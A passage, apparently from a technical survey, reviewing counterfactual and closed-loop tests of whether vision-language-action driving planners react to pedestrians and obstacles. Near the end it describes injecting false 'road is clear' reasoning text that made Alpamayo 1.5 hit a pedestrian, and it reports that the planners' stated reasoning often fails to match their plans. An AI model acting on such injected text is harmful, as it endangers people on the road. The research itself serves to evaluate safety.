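| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 1.68 m | 1.47 m | 0.51 m |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% | 1.97 m | 1.67 m | 0.64 m |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 1.40 m | 1.34 m | 0.22 m |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 1.25 m | 1.19 m | 0.22 m |

These rates are alarming, but they don't show how the planners respond to the hazards, because *ExceptionDrive* does not report an Unsafe Rate for the blind plans. The ranking could therefore partly reflect how far the planners drive.

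The published rates set an upper limit on how much seeing the hazard helped. A blind plan can't be unsafe more than 100% of the time, so seeing the hazard lowered the Unsafe Rate by at most 22 percentage points for ST-P3 and 8 for DrivoR. Even with the hazard visible, these planners entered the hazard region about four times in five or more.

*ExceptionDrive* also reports no control edit, so unrequested changes elsewhere in the images may have caused part of the plan shifts of 1.25 to 2.20 m. AutoVLA's results give some reason to suspect this. Its plans moved by almost 2 m on average in *ExceptionDrive*, mostly forwards or backwards, but when Theodoridis and colleagues changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, many of its plans didn't move and its average contact speed changed by less than 1 km/h. The hazards and scenes were different, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Running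 *ExceptionDrive*'s editor with an instruction to insert something harmless would show how much of the shift comes from the editing.

The type of hazard makes little difference. AutoVLA's Clearance Compliance was between 9.6% and 12.9% in all six hazard families, which range from pedestrians who suddenly emerge to damaged road surfaces. Impromptu VLA's was between 17.9% and 20.3%. A planner that recognised some hazards and missed others would probably show larger differences. The results are consistent with planners that mostly drive on and stay clear only when their path happens to miss the hazard, but confirming this would require the missing blind rates.

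### Which objects move Alpamayo 1

The three studies tested whether planners avoid a hazard. Panda and colleagues instead removed objects one at a time from ordinary scenes to find which ones affect the plan of Alpamayo 1, an earlier model in the same family.

| Object | Number removed | Average plan displacement | Share that moved the plan more than any other object in the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
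| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m | 19.1% |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m | 16.4% |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m | 7.7% |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m | 7.9% |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.40 m | 3.6% |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m | 5.0% |

A car was the most influential object in 78 of the 210 scenes, more than any other type of object, but only because there were so many cars. An object picked at random had about a 7% chance of being the most influential in its scene. Buses and trucks ranked first much more often than that, and people and traffic lights only slightly more often. Most of the people in these scenes probably needed no response, so this doesn't mean that the planner ignores people.

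Removing buses and trucks also leaves the largest gaps to fill, so the repainting may account for part of their influence. The most influential object in a scene covered an average of 38,706 pixels, compared with 13,932 for the second most influential.

The result for traffic lights looks more like sensible driving. Removing a red light moved the plan by 0.76 m on average, and removing a green one moved it by 0.23 m. Removing a red light would also matter more to a driver, because the car could then go. However, Panda and colleagues could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights, and their measure doesn't show whether the car sped up.

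Some rankings make little sense. In one scene, a pedestrian who had already crossed had more influence on the planner than one who was stepping into the car's path. The test conditions may partly explain this, because the test set the other cameras' input to zero and gave the planner only one still image from the front. In a still image, a person leaving the road and a person entering it can look much the same. Because the planner lacked most of its usual visual input, the results may not hold in normal use.

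### Why Alpamayo 1.5 looks blind in one study and responsive in another

AutoVLA is the only planner in all three main studies, and its results are consistent across them. Its driving is almost no better when a pedestrian is visible in its input, whether the tester erases a real pedestrian or inserts a rendered one, and it drives into most of the hazards in *ExceptionDrive*. Its training included both nuPlan and nuScenes data, so unfamiliar scenes are unlikely to be the main reason for these results.

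The results for Alpamayo 1.5 are harder to reconcile. Yang and colleagues measured an HS of 0.01 and the same collision rate with and without the pedestrian, but Theodoridis and colleagues found that seeing a standing pedestrian prevented more than a third of collisions under the best conditions. The two studies differ in several ways.

#### Familiar cameras

Yang and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5 on images from the nuScenes cameras, which only roughly match the views it learned from. Theodoridis and colleagues tested it on both PhysicalAI-AV and NAVSIM, and comparing those results gives an estimate of how much familiar input matters. The table shows the change in the share of plans that avoid a standing pedestrian, and the change in contact speed when both plans still collide. It leaves out collisions with anything else and departures from the road, because PhysicalAI-AV has no maps.

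| Time until the car would reach the pedestrian | Avoided, PhysicalAI-AV | Avoided, NAVSIM | Contact speed, PhysicalAI-AV | Contact speed, NAVSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | +0.2 points | +0.1 points | −4.1 km/h | −1.6 km/h |
| 1.0 second | +5.3 points | +4.1 points | −9.1 km/h | −4.5 km/h |
| 1.5 seconds | +21.6 points | +14.5 points | −10.3 km/h | −5.4 km/h |
| 2.0 seconds | +35.7 points | +20.4 points | −8.8 km/h | −4.8 km/h |

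At two seconds, unfamiliar input reduces the benefit by a little under half. With a crossing pedestrian, the benefit falls from 35.2 to 9.5 points, but with a car it is slightly larger on NAVSIM than on PhysicalAI-AV. The scenes and speeds also differ between the two datasets, so the cameras may not account for all of the difference. Alpamayo 1.5 clearly still responds when its input is unfamiliar, so the cameras alone can't explain a response close to zero.

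#### Time to react

The table also shows that the benefit depends steeply on the available time. Most of the nuScenes pedestrians stood 5 to 12 m away. At 8 m/s, the car's front would reach them in 0.4 to 1.25 seconds, and Alpamayo 1.5 avoids few collisions in that range even with familiar cameras. Its collision rate of 11.2% also corresponds to only about ten frames, so avoiding one collision in ten would change the count by about one frame.

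The short time to react therefore explains much of why the collision rate didn't change, but not why the plans hardly slowed down. Theodoridis and colleagues found lower contact speeds even with one second or less to react, while the median planned distance in the Singapore scenes changed by 8 cm at most.

#### Position and speed

An inserted pedestrian stands in the middle of the car's path and faces the car. A real pedestrian in the Singapore scenes counts as requiring a reaction if the blind plan would pass within a metre of them, which includes people at the edge of the road. Alpamayo 1.5 may respond to somebody directly ahead but not to somebody it would narrowly miss, which seems to be one of the likelier explanations.

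Another difference is that the altered speeds contradict the camera frames in most of the Singapore cases, while the recordings with inserted objects have no such contradiction. Alpamayo 1.5 relies so heavily on past motion that an invented motion record could well affect its plan more than a pedestrian in the images does.

#### Removal compared with insertion

Removing a pedestrian from the input tends to understate the planner's response, because traces of the pedestrian or other reasons to slow down may remain. Inserting one can overstate the response if the planner brakes only because the figure looks out of place. Theodoridis and colleagues did not report how the Alpamayo models respond to the same figures at the side of the road, so the size of any overstatement is unknown.

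*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* comes closest to separating the effect of the editing method from the effect of the cameras, because it removed objects from PhysicalAI-AV input, which was familiar to Alpamayo 1.5. But it removed objects named in the planner's reasoning, not objects the planner would have hit, and it measures displacement instead of clearance. A more direct test would insert a pedestrian into a PhysicalAI-AV clip and then erase the pedestrian by inpainting. The original clip shows the true empty road, so any difference between the plan made from it and the plan made from the inpainted clip would come from the removal method.

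#### Time horizon and scoring

The different time horizons are probably a minor factor. Yang and colleagues score the first 2.5 seconds of each plan, and Theodoridis and colleagues score four seconds. A shorter window captures less of a gradual slowdown, but a large slowdown would be easy to see in either study. If Alpamayo 1.5's speed fell steadily until it was 13 km/h below that of the blind plan near the end of four seconds, the two plans would lie 2.6 m apart on average over four seconds and about 1 m apart over the first 2.5. The longer window is also a stricter test for collisions, because it includes those that a braking car has after 2.5 seconds.

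The scoring matters more, because HS can be negative for a plan that brakes gently and still hits the pedestrian, and Alpamayo 1.5 often brakes too weakly. The scores for a few successful stops and many weak braking attempts could therefore average to about zero. This could hide a response in the nuScenes results, but not in the median planned distances from Singapore, which don't depend on HS.

The evidence suggests that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to a person or car directly ahead, especially when the cameras are familiar and it has at least 1.5 seconds to react, but that it usually brakes too little. The near-zero result is probably due to short distances, people who are not directly ahead, and contradictory speed information. Incomplete removal may also contribute.

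Cercola and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. Their CARLA scenes had a stationary obstacle visible 8 to 30 m ahead, and 58% of Alpamayo 1.5's plans ran into it at one group of sites and 65% at another. In the reconstructed scenes that required braking, the planner slowed by about 2 m/s, which was often too little.

### Newer tests and developers' responses

Cercola and colleagues also tested Senna, which outputs a driving decision in words instead of a path. It output a decision to slow down or stop in 12% of scenes with a hazard and in 12% of the matching scenes without one, even though it often described the stopped vehicle. Changing its speed input, however, changed how often it braked.

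*Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) lets planners drive through reconstructed scenes and adds rendered pedestrians who move dangerously. The average driving score of seven planners fell from 88.8 to 47.4. The planners stayed on the road almost as reliably as before, but collisions ended many drives early, and the share of the route completed fell by 36.6 percentage points.

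DiffusionDrive did no better than average in this test. Its score fell from 94.6 to 51.9, and its no-collision score fell by 12.8 points, compared with an average drop of 12.9. This fits the warning that short plans offer only limited protection. Without the added pedestrians, DiffusionDrive completed 99% of its route, so its caution in single plans evidently doesn't stop it from covering the distance when it can replan repeatedly. However, the test compares scenes with and without a dangerous pedestrian, so it measures how many collisions the pedestrian adds but not how many the planner avoided.

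No developer of these planners appears to have published a direct reply to the three main studies. The closest is work by Cercola and colleagues, one of whom is at NVIDIA, which developed Alpamayo. Their work supports the finding that Alpamayo 1.5 often fails to brake for obstacles.

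## How far a verdict reaches: sample size, new cities and closed loop

Most verdicts on these planners rest on a few hundred recorded moments, with one plan for each. That sample is ample for some verdicts but far too small for others. Even a precise verdict from one set of recordings may not hold in another city, or once the car acts on its plans.

### How many frames a verdict needs

Yang and colleagues measured how much each result depends on which frames are in the sample. They had results from all six planners for the same 170 nuScenes frames. They drew n of these frames at random, recomputed the result, and repeated this 400 times. Then they fitted the spread of the 400 results with this formula:

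sd(n) = a · √(1/n − 1/M), with M = 170

The constant a reflects how much the result varies from frame to frame. The spread reaches zero at n = 170 because every draw then contains the whole pool. This is the standard formula for sampling without replacement, so a good fit is expected and is useful only for estimating a. A tester who collects new frames should expect a spread of a/√n, which at 85 frames is 41% larger than the formula gives.

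A result is clearly above or below a threshold when it differs from the threshold by more than about twice the spread. With new frames, the spread is a/√n, so this takes roughly n = (1.96 · a / distance)² frames, and halving the distance quadruples the number needed.

| Verdict | Frames needed |
|---|---|
| Darkening the image moves the plan more than removing the pedestrian does | at most 14 for every planner |
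| The planned distance differs from the human's | at most 51 for four planners, hundreds to thousands for AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 |
| Order of the planners by planned distance | 10 |
| Order of the planners by specificity | 40 |
| Hazard sensitivity (HS) differs from zero | 57 to 1,326, with no figure for SimLingo |

AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 need so many frames for planned distance because they plan to drive about as far as the human did, leaving little difference to detect. The figures for the two orders depend on a lenient criterion. Yang and colleagues count an order as stable if nearly all draws have a rank correlation of at least 0.6 with the full order. If the top planner dropped to fourth place, the correlation would still be 0.66.

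HS needs the most frames because it is close to zero for every planner and only cases that require a reaction count towards it. In the NAVSIM scenes, those were 11 to 30% of cases. The formula also fits HS poorly, and for four planners the number needed exceeds the 170 frames available, so the figure of 1,326 is a rough guide at best.

Yang and colleagues count each frame as five seconds of driving near a pedestrian, so 14 to 51 frames correspond to between 3 and 13 nuScenes clips. This estimate is probably optimistic, because four frames from one clip often show the same street, and perhaps the same pedestrian, so they vary less than four frames drawn at random from the pool.

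### An interval for the avoidance rate

The 15 genuine avoidances in 787 reaction-required cases also need a margin of error. For a small proportion p from n cases, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.0191 and n = 787, this becomes (0.0215 ± 0.0099) / 1.005, or 1.2% to 3.1%.

The 787 cases come from only 246 scenes, so they are not independent. Each scene can appear up to 18 times, once for each combination of six planners and three speeds. These cases share the same street and pedestrian, and mostly the same edited image. If the pedestrian is hard to see or the inpainting is poor, many of them may fail together. The 787 cases therefore provide less information than 787 separate scenes would.

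The published totals don't show how many fewer independent cases these results are worth. If they were worth half as many, the interval would be 0.9% to 3.8%. If they were worth a tenth as many, its upper end would be about 8%. Avoidance is rare under any of these assumptions. At the recorded speeds alone, there was one avoidance in 53 cases, which gives a much wider interval of 0.3% to 10% even if the cases are independent.

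These intervals are for the six planners combined. Each planner has about 80 to 220 reaction-required cases. A planner with no avoidances in 80 cases could still have a true avoidance rate of nearly 4%.

### Resampling scenes with both plans together

A bootstrap can account for shared scenes without a formula. The tester draws as many scenes as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then recomputes the result, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of results. For Yang and colleagues' count, each draw should select whole scenes, with all their planners and speeds.

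Theodoridis and colleagues use a paired bootstrap to measure how much seeing an inserted object helps. It keeps the sighted and blind plans for each scene together, so differences in difficulty between scenes largely cancel out.

The width of a paired interval depends on how often the two plans have different outcomes. AutoVLA's benefit with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead was 0.96 percentage points, a net 31 of 3,228 scenes. If seeing the pedestrian made 31 unsafe plans safe and no safe plans unsafe, the interval would be about 0.6 to 1.3 points. If it made 131 unsafe plans safe and 100 safe plans unsafe, the benefit would be the same, but the interval would run from just above zero to 1.9 points.

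An interval of this kind does not cover errors that affect the whole test. If the editor leaves a visible trace in one removal out of twelve, collecting more scenes makes the average more precise but does not reduce the resulting bias.

### From Boston to Singapore

A tester usually wants to know how a planner will behave somewhere new. Yang and colleagues made seven predictions from 88 Boston frames and checked them on 148 frames from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. They fixed the rules for judging the predictions before computing any Singapore result, so they could not later choose whichever measure agreed with the predictions.

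| Prediction | Result in Singapore | Held? |
|---|---|---|
| Darkening moves every planner's plans more than removing the pedestrian does | Ratio of removal to darkening below 0.70 for every planner, even at the upper confidence limit | Yes |
| HS stays below 0.15, even at its upper confidence limit | Limits of 0.18 for DiffusionDrive and 0.20 for DiffusionDriveV2 | No |
| The order by planned distance stays similar, with SimLingo longest and DiffusionDrive shortest | Rank correlation 0.90 | Yes |
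| The order by specificity stays similar, with SimLingo lowest | Rank correlation 0.60, exactly the minimum set | Yes |
| More than 70% of 15 measured values stay within their Boston intervals | 60% | No |
| Planners whose plans shift in less related directions after darkening and removal change less between cities | Rank correlation −0.90, the opposite of the prediction | No |
| SimLingo collides most, and seeing the pedestrian changes its rate by less than 3 points | Difference of 2.7 points | Yes |

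The table covers five planners. Yang and colleagues left out Alpamayo 1.5 because NVIDIA released it after the registration and they measured it in both cities at once. Including the older Alpamayo model, which they had registered, changes none of the seven outcomes.

Five planners provide only limited evidence for the two predicted orders, because a random order would satisfy the prediction about planned distance 5% of the time and the one about specificity 9% of the time. The evidence for the lighting verdict is stronger because the result held for each planner separately and was far from the threshold.

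The HS prediction failed in Singapore because 148 frames were too few to show that the true values for DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 lie below 0.15. The estimates were still only 0.09 and 0.11, so the failure doesn't mean that the planners began to avoid pedestrians there.

The drift in measured values is also partly chance. Even if the two cities were identical, only about 88% of the Singapore values, or 13 of 15, should fall within the Boston intervals, because both sets of estimates vary. Only nine did, so some of the drift is probably real. A tester could reasonably expect the least steady planner in one city to be among the least steady in the next, but shouldn't rely on a specificity of 0.78 to stay the same.

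Both sets of frames come from nuScenes, which used the same sensor set-up in the two cities, so the registered test can't show whether the verdicts would hold with different sensors.

### Predicting behaviour without edits

Yang and colleagues also changed the dataset in a later comparison, which they had not registered in advance. They ranked all six planners by how often each stayed at least 1.5 seconds away from pedestrians in the NAVSIM Singapore scenes, and looked for earlier measurements that gave a similar ranking.

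| Earlier measurement on nuScenes | Needs edited images? | Rank correlation with behaviour in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity, Boston | Yes | 0.83 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | No | 0.81 |
| Time to collision with pedestrians, Boston | No | 0.77 |
| Planned distance, Boston | No | −0.77 |
| Ratio of removal to darkening, Boston | Yes | −0.37 |

The best edited test did no better than a simple count. With six planners, swapping two neighbours in the ranking is enough to move a correlation from 0.83 to 0.77. None of these correlations reaches the 0.89 needed for significance. Part of the agreement also comes from SimLingo, which ranks last on specificity, time to collision and behaviour in Singapore. Without it, the correlations for specificity and time to collision fall to 0.70 and 0.60.

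Planned distance probably explains much of what the simple counts predict, because planners with short plans stay away from pedestrians in any city. A count on unedited frames is therefore a good start for ranking existing planners, though it can't show why one planner ranks above another.

### What a single plan cannot show

All of these measurements evaluate one plan at a time. On the road, a planner makes a new plan several times a second, and the car follows only the beginning of each. A single plan can therefore overstate or understate how well the policy would respond to a hazard while driving.

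Suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s with its bumper 16 m from a standing pedestrian. One planner brakes at 5 m/s², but only once the pedestrian is within 10 m. Its first plan holds the speed and hits the pedestrian, so an open-loop test records no reaction. If it replans every quarter of a second, the car begins to brake after 0.75 seconds and stops 3.6 m short of the pedestrian. Another planner always plans to hold its speed for one second and then brake at the same rate. Its first plan stops in time, after 14.4 m, but each new plan postpones the braking, so the car never slows down.

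Theodoridis and colleagues acknowledge that their test misses reactions that develop over several plans. Testing at four distances partly makes up for this, because it shows what a planner would do as the hazard gets closer. The four planners trained on NAVSIM gained less than 6 points at every distance, so they show no sign of a strong late reaction. The Alpamayo models are harder to judge because they do brake, though often too weakly, and each new plan would start from a lower speed.

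The ego status also changes. In an open-loop test it comes from the human's drive, but in closed loop it reflects the planner's own driving after the first step, so the planner can no longer copy braking that a human has already begun. Löwens and colleagues point to this change in discussing why DrivoR's advantage over versions without cameras grew substantially when the planners drove in closed loop in RealEngine.

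### What closed-loop tests add and give up

Closed-loop tests can show late reactions, postponed braking and the effects of earlier mistakes. But the paired images usually stop matching exactly once the two drives diverge. Most of these tests also render every image.

#### *NeuroNCAP*: a braking rule as a check

In *NeuroNCAP*, the car and another vehicle would collide after about four seconds if neither changed speed or direction. The table shows how often two planners collided, with and without an added step that moves the planned positions away from objects the planner has detected.

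| Planner | Stationary vehicle | Oncoming vehicle | Vehicle from the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network alone | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| VAD, network alone | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| UniAD, with added step | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD, with added step | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule using UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |

The braking rule in the last row brakes whenever UniAD detects an object in a corridor reaching two seconds ahead. It avoided most stationary vehicles, so UniAD had usually detected them early enough to stop. This test is a useful substitute for a blind run because it rules out two explanations, that the planner could not detect the hazard and that it had no time to brake.

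*NeuroNCAP* doesn't measure what the planner would have done if it hadn't seen the other vehicle. Its score gives partial credit for hitting that vehicle more slowly than a car that takes no action would, so a planner that always drives slowly could earn credit without reacting at all. Each scenario is run 100 times with small variations, but all of the scenarios come from only 14 recorded sequences. The repetitions make the results more precise for those streets but don't show how they would differ elsewhere.

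#### HUGSIM: driving on in reconstructed streets

HUGSIM lets a planner drive through reconstructed streets for much longer. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used it to separate the effect of rendering from the effect of closed-loop driving. Each of three planners had almost the same L2 error on rendered images as on real ones, but UniAD's error grew considerably once it followed its own plans, because small deviations led it into positions unlike those in its training data.

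Only 10 of Lin and colleagues' test scenes contain a road user who deliberately endangers the car. If a planner crashed in five of them, the 95% interval for its crash rate would run from 24% to 76%. Closed-loop testing also doesn't guarantee that a planner's score depends much on seeing the traffic. When Löwens and colleagues gave DrivoR memories of earlier drives instead of current camera images, it scored 32.2% on HUGSIM, compared with 36.4% with cameras.

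Rendering errors can themselves make a driving policy react. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows blurring around moving vehicles in HUGSIM and reports that planners often misidentify it as an obstacle.

#### Fail2Drive: matched routes with a different hazard

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) keeps more of the paired design. It uses 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic set-up, but one contains a familiar CARLA situation and the other a changed version, which may, for example, replace a pedestrian with an animal or block the road completely. Seven learned planners drove each route with three random seeds. Their success rates fell by an average of 22.8%, in relative terms, from the familiar routes to the changed ones.

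A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's data succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the changed ones, so nearly all the changed situations were solvable. Some pairs add harmless objects, such as a construction site in the next lane, and work much like control edits. Most planners handled these well, though SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 slowed by about 10%.

A drop in success between these paired routes shows that a planner depends on how a hazard looks or behaves. Because both routes may contain a hazard, the drop doesn't measure how much the planner gains from seeing it, which is what edited pairs measure. SimLingo succeeded on 79.3% of the familiar routes but collided in 87% of the cases where a group of pedestrians walked along its lane. It can evidently handle many hazards that resemble its CARLA training, which supports the view that its poor results on real images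 partly reflect the change from simulation.

#### NavSafe-∞: events from real recordings

Bao and colleagues released the NavSafe-∞ benchmark in September 2026. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports that it contains 280 safety-relevant events in 28 categories, reconstructed from real drives. A version of ReCogDrive trained only by imitation succeeded in 29.4% of them. According to *AutoAgent0* (2026), the simulator replays two seconds of the recording, then the planner drives until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time. Every planner runs with the same preset random seeds.

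These scenes resemble ReCogDrive's training data more closely than CARLA does. But Theodoridis and colleagues note that only some of the events require a prompt reaction, so the low success rate doesn't measure how often the policy fails to brake.

#### A closed-loop version of the blind plan

A simulator could recover part of the missing comparison by running each event twice from the same starting point and seed. In one run, the planner's images show the hazard. In the other, the renderer leaves it out, but the simulator still counts any collision with it. The difference between the two collision rates would be the closed-loop benefit of seeing the hazard. The outcomes could still be compared event by event, although individual plans would no longer form exact pairs after the first step.

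### Whether open-loop responses predict closed-loop collisions

General driving scores give mixed evidence on whether open-loop results predict closed-loop performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published NAVSIM results with closed-loop scores on Bench2Drive. Across eight planners, the rank correlation was 0.90 for the whole NAVSIM score, 0.83 for its progress term and only 0.45 for its collision term. SafeDrive had the best collision term but came fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly.

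Open-loop collisions may still be informative despite the low figure for them. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision term, so there was little difference to rank them by, and the Bench2Drive score covers much more than collisions.

Zhao and colleagues compared a four-second open-loop score with closed-loop drives of 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. The score correlated fairly well with the four-second drives, which are about as long as one plan, but the correlation fell rapidly for longer drives. An open-loop response is therefore more likely to predict how the planner drives over the next few seconds than over a whole drive.

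None of these comparisons uses a planner's response to a hazard. The closest direct evidence comes from Cercola and colleagues, who compared Alpamayo 1.5 and VaVAM. The two planners collided equally often in closed loop, although VaVAM had looked much safer in single plans. Scoring VaVAM's blind plans as well might have revealed its sideways drift before the closed-loop test.

Three planners appear in both Yang and colleagues' test and *BridgeSim*, which allows a rough comparison. The *BridgeSim* figures are for eight-second drives.

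| Planner | HS, open loop | Collision score, closed loop (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.10 | 93.5 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.06 | 95.4 |
| LTF | 0.03 | 95.5 |

The two orders are exactly opposite, which would happen by chance one time in six. *BridgeSim* also counts collisions with all kinds of traffic and uses images from a game engine, so the planners may have failed for reasons unrelated to pedestrians. No published study appears to have used edited pairs to measure the benefit of seeing a hazard, then run the same planners in closed loop on the same scenes and counted collisions.

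## Finding where the response is lost, and whether training restores it

A paired test can show that a planner drives into a visible pedestrian, but not why. The planner may have failed to detect the pedestrian, or it may have detected the pedestrian without changing its plan. It may also be unable to brake hard because its training included few examples of hard braking. Cercola and colleagues try to tell these causes apart by intervening inside the planner. The right fix depends on the cause, since better image recognition won't help a planner that already detects the pedestrian.

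The Alpamayo models suit this kind of study because they have separable parts. A vision-language model processes the camera images and writes a sentence of reasoning. A path generator then produces the plan from the image signals, the car's past motion and that reasoning.

### Whether the hazard registers inside the planner

In Cercola and colleagues' matched CARLA scenes, a classifier that detected the obstacle from Alpamayo 1.5's internal image signals scored 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet in every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 m ahead, the planner produced plans that ran into it. The image signals therefore contained information about the obstacle, at least in simulated images. But a classifier can pick up information that the planner never uses, so the score doesn't show that this information reached the path generator.

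Panda and colleagues traced the effect of removing objects through the layers of Alpamayo 1. Most removals hardly changed the last token before the path generator takes over. The researchers split the removals at the median by how much this token changed, and again by how much the accuracy of the model's best path changed. Both changes were above their medians for 33% of objects and below them for another 33%. Only the token change was above its median for 17%, and only the accuracy change was for the remaining 17%. Each group would contain 25% if the two changes were unrelated, so they are related, but only loosely.

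An object can affect the path without changing the last token. Theodoridis and colleagues explain that in the newer Alpamayo models, the path generator also has direct access to the stored image signals. A small change at the last token is therefore weak evidence that the planner ignored an object.

### Correct reasoning, too little braking

In Theodoridis and colleagues' PhysicalAI-AV scenes, both Alpamayo models usually named the inserted pedestrian as a reason to slow down or stop, but most of the plans didn't brake enough. The response to pedestrians is therefore mostly lost after the reasoning. Alpamayo 2's weaker braking probably also arises after the reasoning, because the two models described a standing pedestrian as being in the lane about equally often (60% for Alpamayo 1.5 and 56% for Alpamayo 2).

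For stationary cars, by contrast, the reasoning itself is often wrong. Alpamayo 1.5 usually wrote that it should keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, and it described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases, compared with 24% for Alpamayo 2. A plan that followed this reasoning perfectly might still hit the car.

AutoVLA can also write out its reasoning, but in these scenes it produced the same generic text every time. It never wrote a correct warning, so its failure to brake can't be explained by a failure to follow one.

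#### Swapping the texts

To find out how much the reasoning affects the plan, Theodoridis and colleagues swapped the texts between the original and edited scenes. They paired images showing the pedestrian with the text from the empty road, and images of the empty road with a text warning of a pedestrian. They scored all the plans in the scene that contains the pedestrian, and did the same with inserted cars.

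Showing the hazard in the planner's images improved safety more than only adding a warning to the text. When the images did show the hazard, the plans were safer with matching text than with text from the empty road, so the reasoning has some effect. The warning alone may have had less effect because a warning about somebody who isn't in the images is an unusual input.

A second experiment avoids this mismatch. Theodoridis and colleagues kept the hazard visible and replaced the planner's own reasoning with a fixed sentence. When that sentence was an instruction to stop immediately, Alpamayo 1.5's no-collision rate rose by 6.9 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on the object, but more than half of its plans still ended in a collision. None of the fixed sentences changed Alpamayo 2's rate by more than 2.6 points.

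Alpamayo 2 seems to rely less on its reasoning in general than Alpamayo 1.5 does. Hiding the reasoning text from the path generator moved Alpamayo 2's plans by 0.55 m and Alpamayo 1.5's by 0.89 m. New random noise affects the two models equally, so the difference is not just due to Alpamayo 1.5 being less steady.

### Changing what the reasoning says

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* covers more planners and more ways of altering the text. Manalu and colleagues kept the images fixed, edited each planner's own reasoning and measured how far the plan moved. Since a planner may react to any new wording, they also tested a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

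effect of an edit = displacement after the edit − displacement after the paraphrase

If a reversed decision moves the plan by 0.7 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.1 m, the effect is the difference, 0.6 m. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the distance the plan moves when the planner's cameras are blanked.

| Edit to the reasoning | AutoVLA, DriveLM | ORION, DriveLM | AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV |
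|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 19% | 7% | 26% | 7% | 0% |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 17% | 8% | 17% | 1% | 3% |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% | 14% |
| Rewrite the decision as a different one | 8% | −1% | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Negate the decision with a set phrase | 1% | 4% | 1% | 3% | 18% |

Only Alpamayo 1.5 responds consistently to the meaning of its reasoning, but the strongest edit reached just 19.46% of the blanking effect, or 0.64 m on average. AutoVLA reacts more when the text is removed than when the decision in it is changed.

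These percentages measure how much a plan moved, not whether the move matched the text. Manalu and colleagues therefore took unedited scenes in which the reasoning text described a move to the left or right, and checked which side the plan ended on. AutoVLA's plan matched its text in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes, but Alpamayo 1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 PhysicalAI-AV scenes, which is no better than chance.

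This seems to contradict the table, where Alpamayo 1.5 is the planner that responds to meaning. However, AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction such as "turn left", which could determine both its text and its plan without the text influencing the plan. Alpamayo 1.5's stated moves include slight nudges around obstacles, and on a bend the curve of the road can easily affect the car's direction more than a nudge does. The comparison shows that Alpamayo 1.5's stated direction poorly predicts where the car will end up, but it may exaggerate how often the planner does the opposite of what its text says.

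When Manalu and colleagues removed the object mentioned in the planner's reasoning text, the new text no longer mentioned it, but the new plan didn't always match that text. In one scene, the text from Alpamayo 1.5 first described nudging right around a stopped truck. With the truck removed, the text described nudging left for another vehicle, but the plan stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues found such cases by inspection and don't report a rate, so it's unclear how common they are.

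### When inserted text does change the driving

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of reasoning on Alpamayo 1.5. They drove it along empty CARLA roads and replaced its reasoning at every step with a warning about a car ahead. Each plan became only 0.39 m shorter over two seconds, but after 5.9 seconds of driving, the car had travelled 20.1 m less than without the warning. As a control, they passed the planner's own text through the same replacement procedure, which left the individual plans unchanged.

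Small effects on single plans can evidently add up, likely because Alpamayo 1.5 relies heavily on past motion. A slight slowdown becomes part of the motion record, the next plan continues it, and the repeated warning slows the car a little more.

Text could also override the cameras. With a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text saying that the road was clear, the planner hit the pedestrian in all four trials. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it hit the pedestrian in three of four. The same text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Without the false text, the planner stopped in every trial, much better than it did in Cercola and colleagues' reconstructed scenes. But it was overcautious in this simulator, and on one empty road it got stuck because of speed bumps and animals that didn't exist. CARLA images are unlike the planner's training data, so Nguyen and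 colleagues treat the measured effects as upper limits.

Their results for ORION, which learned to drive in CARLA, don't have this problem. One of ORION's own texts that led to braking shortened the planned distance by 0.44 m. Shuffling the words of that text had almost the same effect (0.43 m), and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect (0.85 m). So ORION's plans depend on the text but not on its meaning, a distinction the experiment would have missed if it had only deleted the text.

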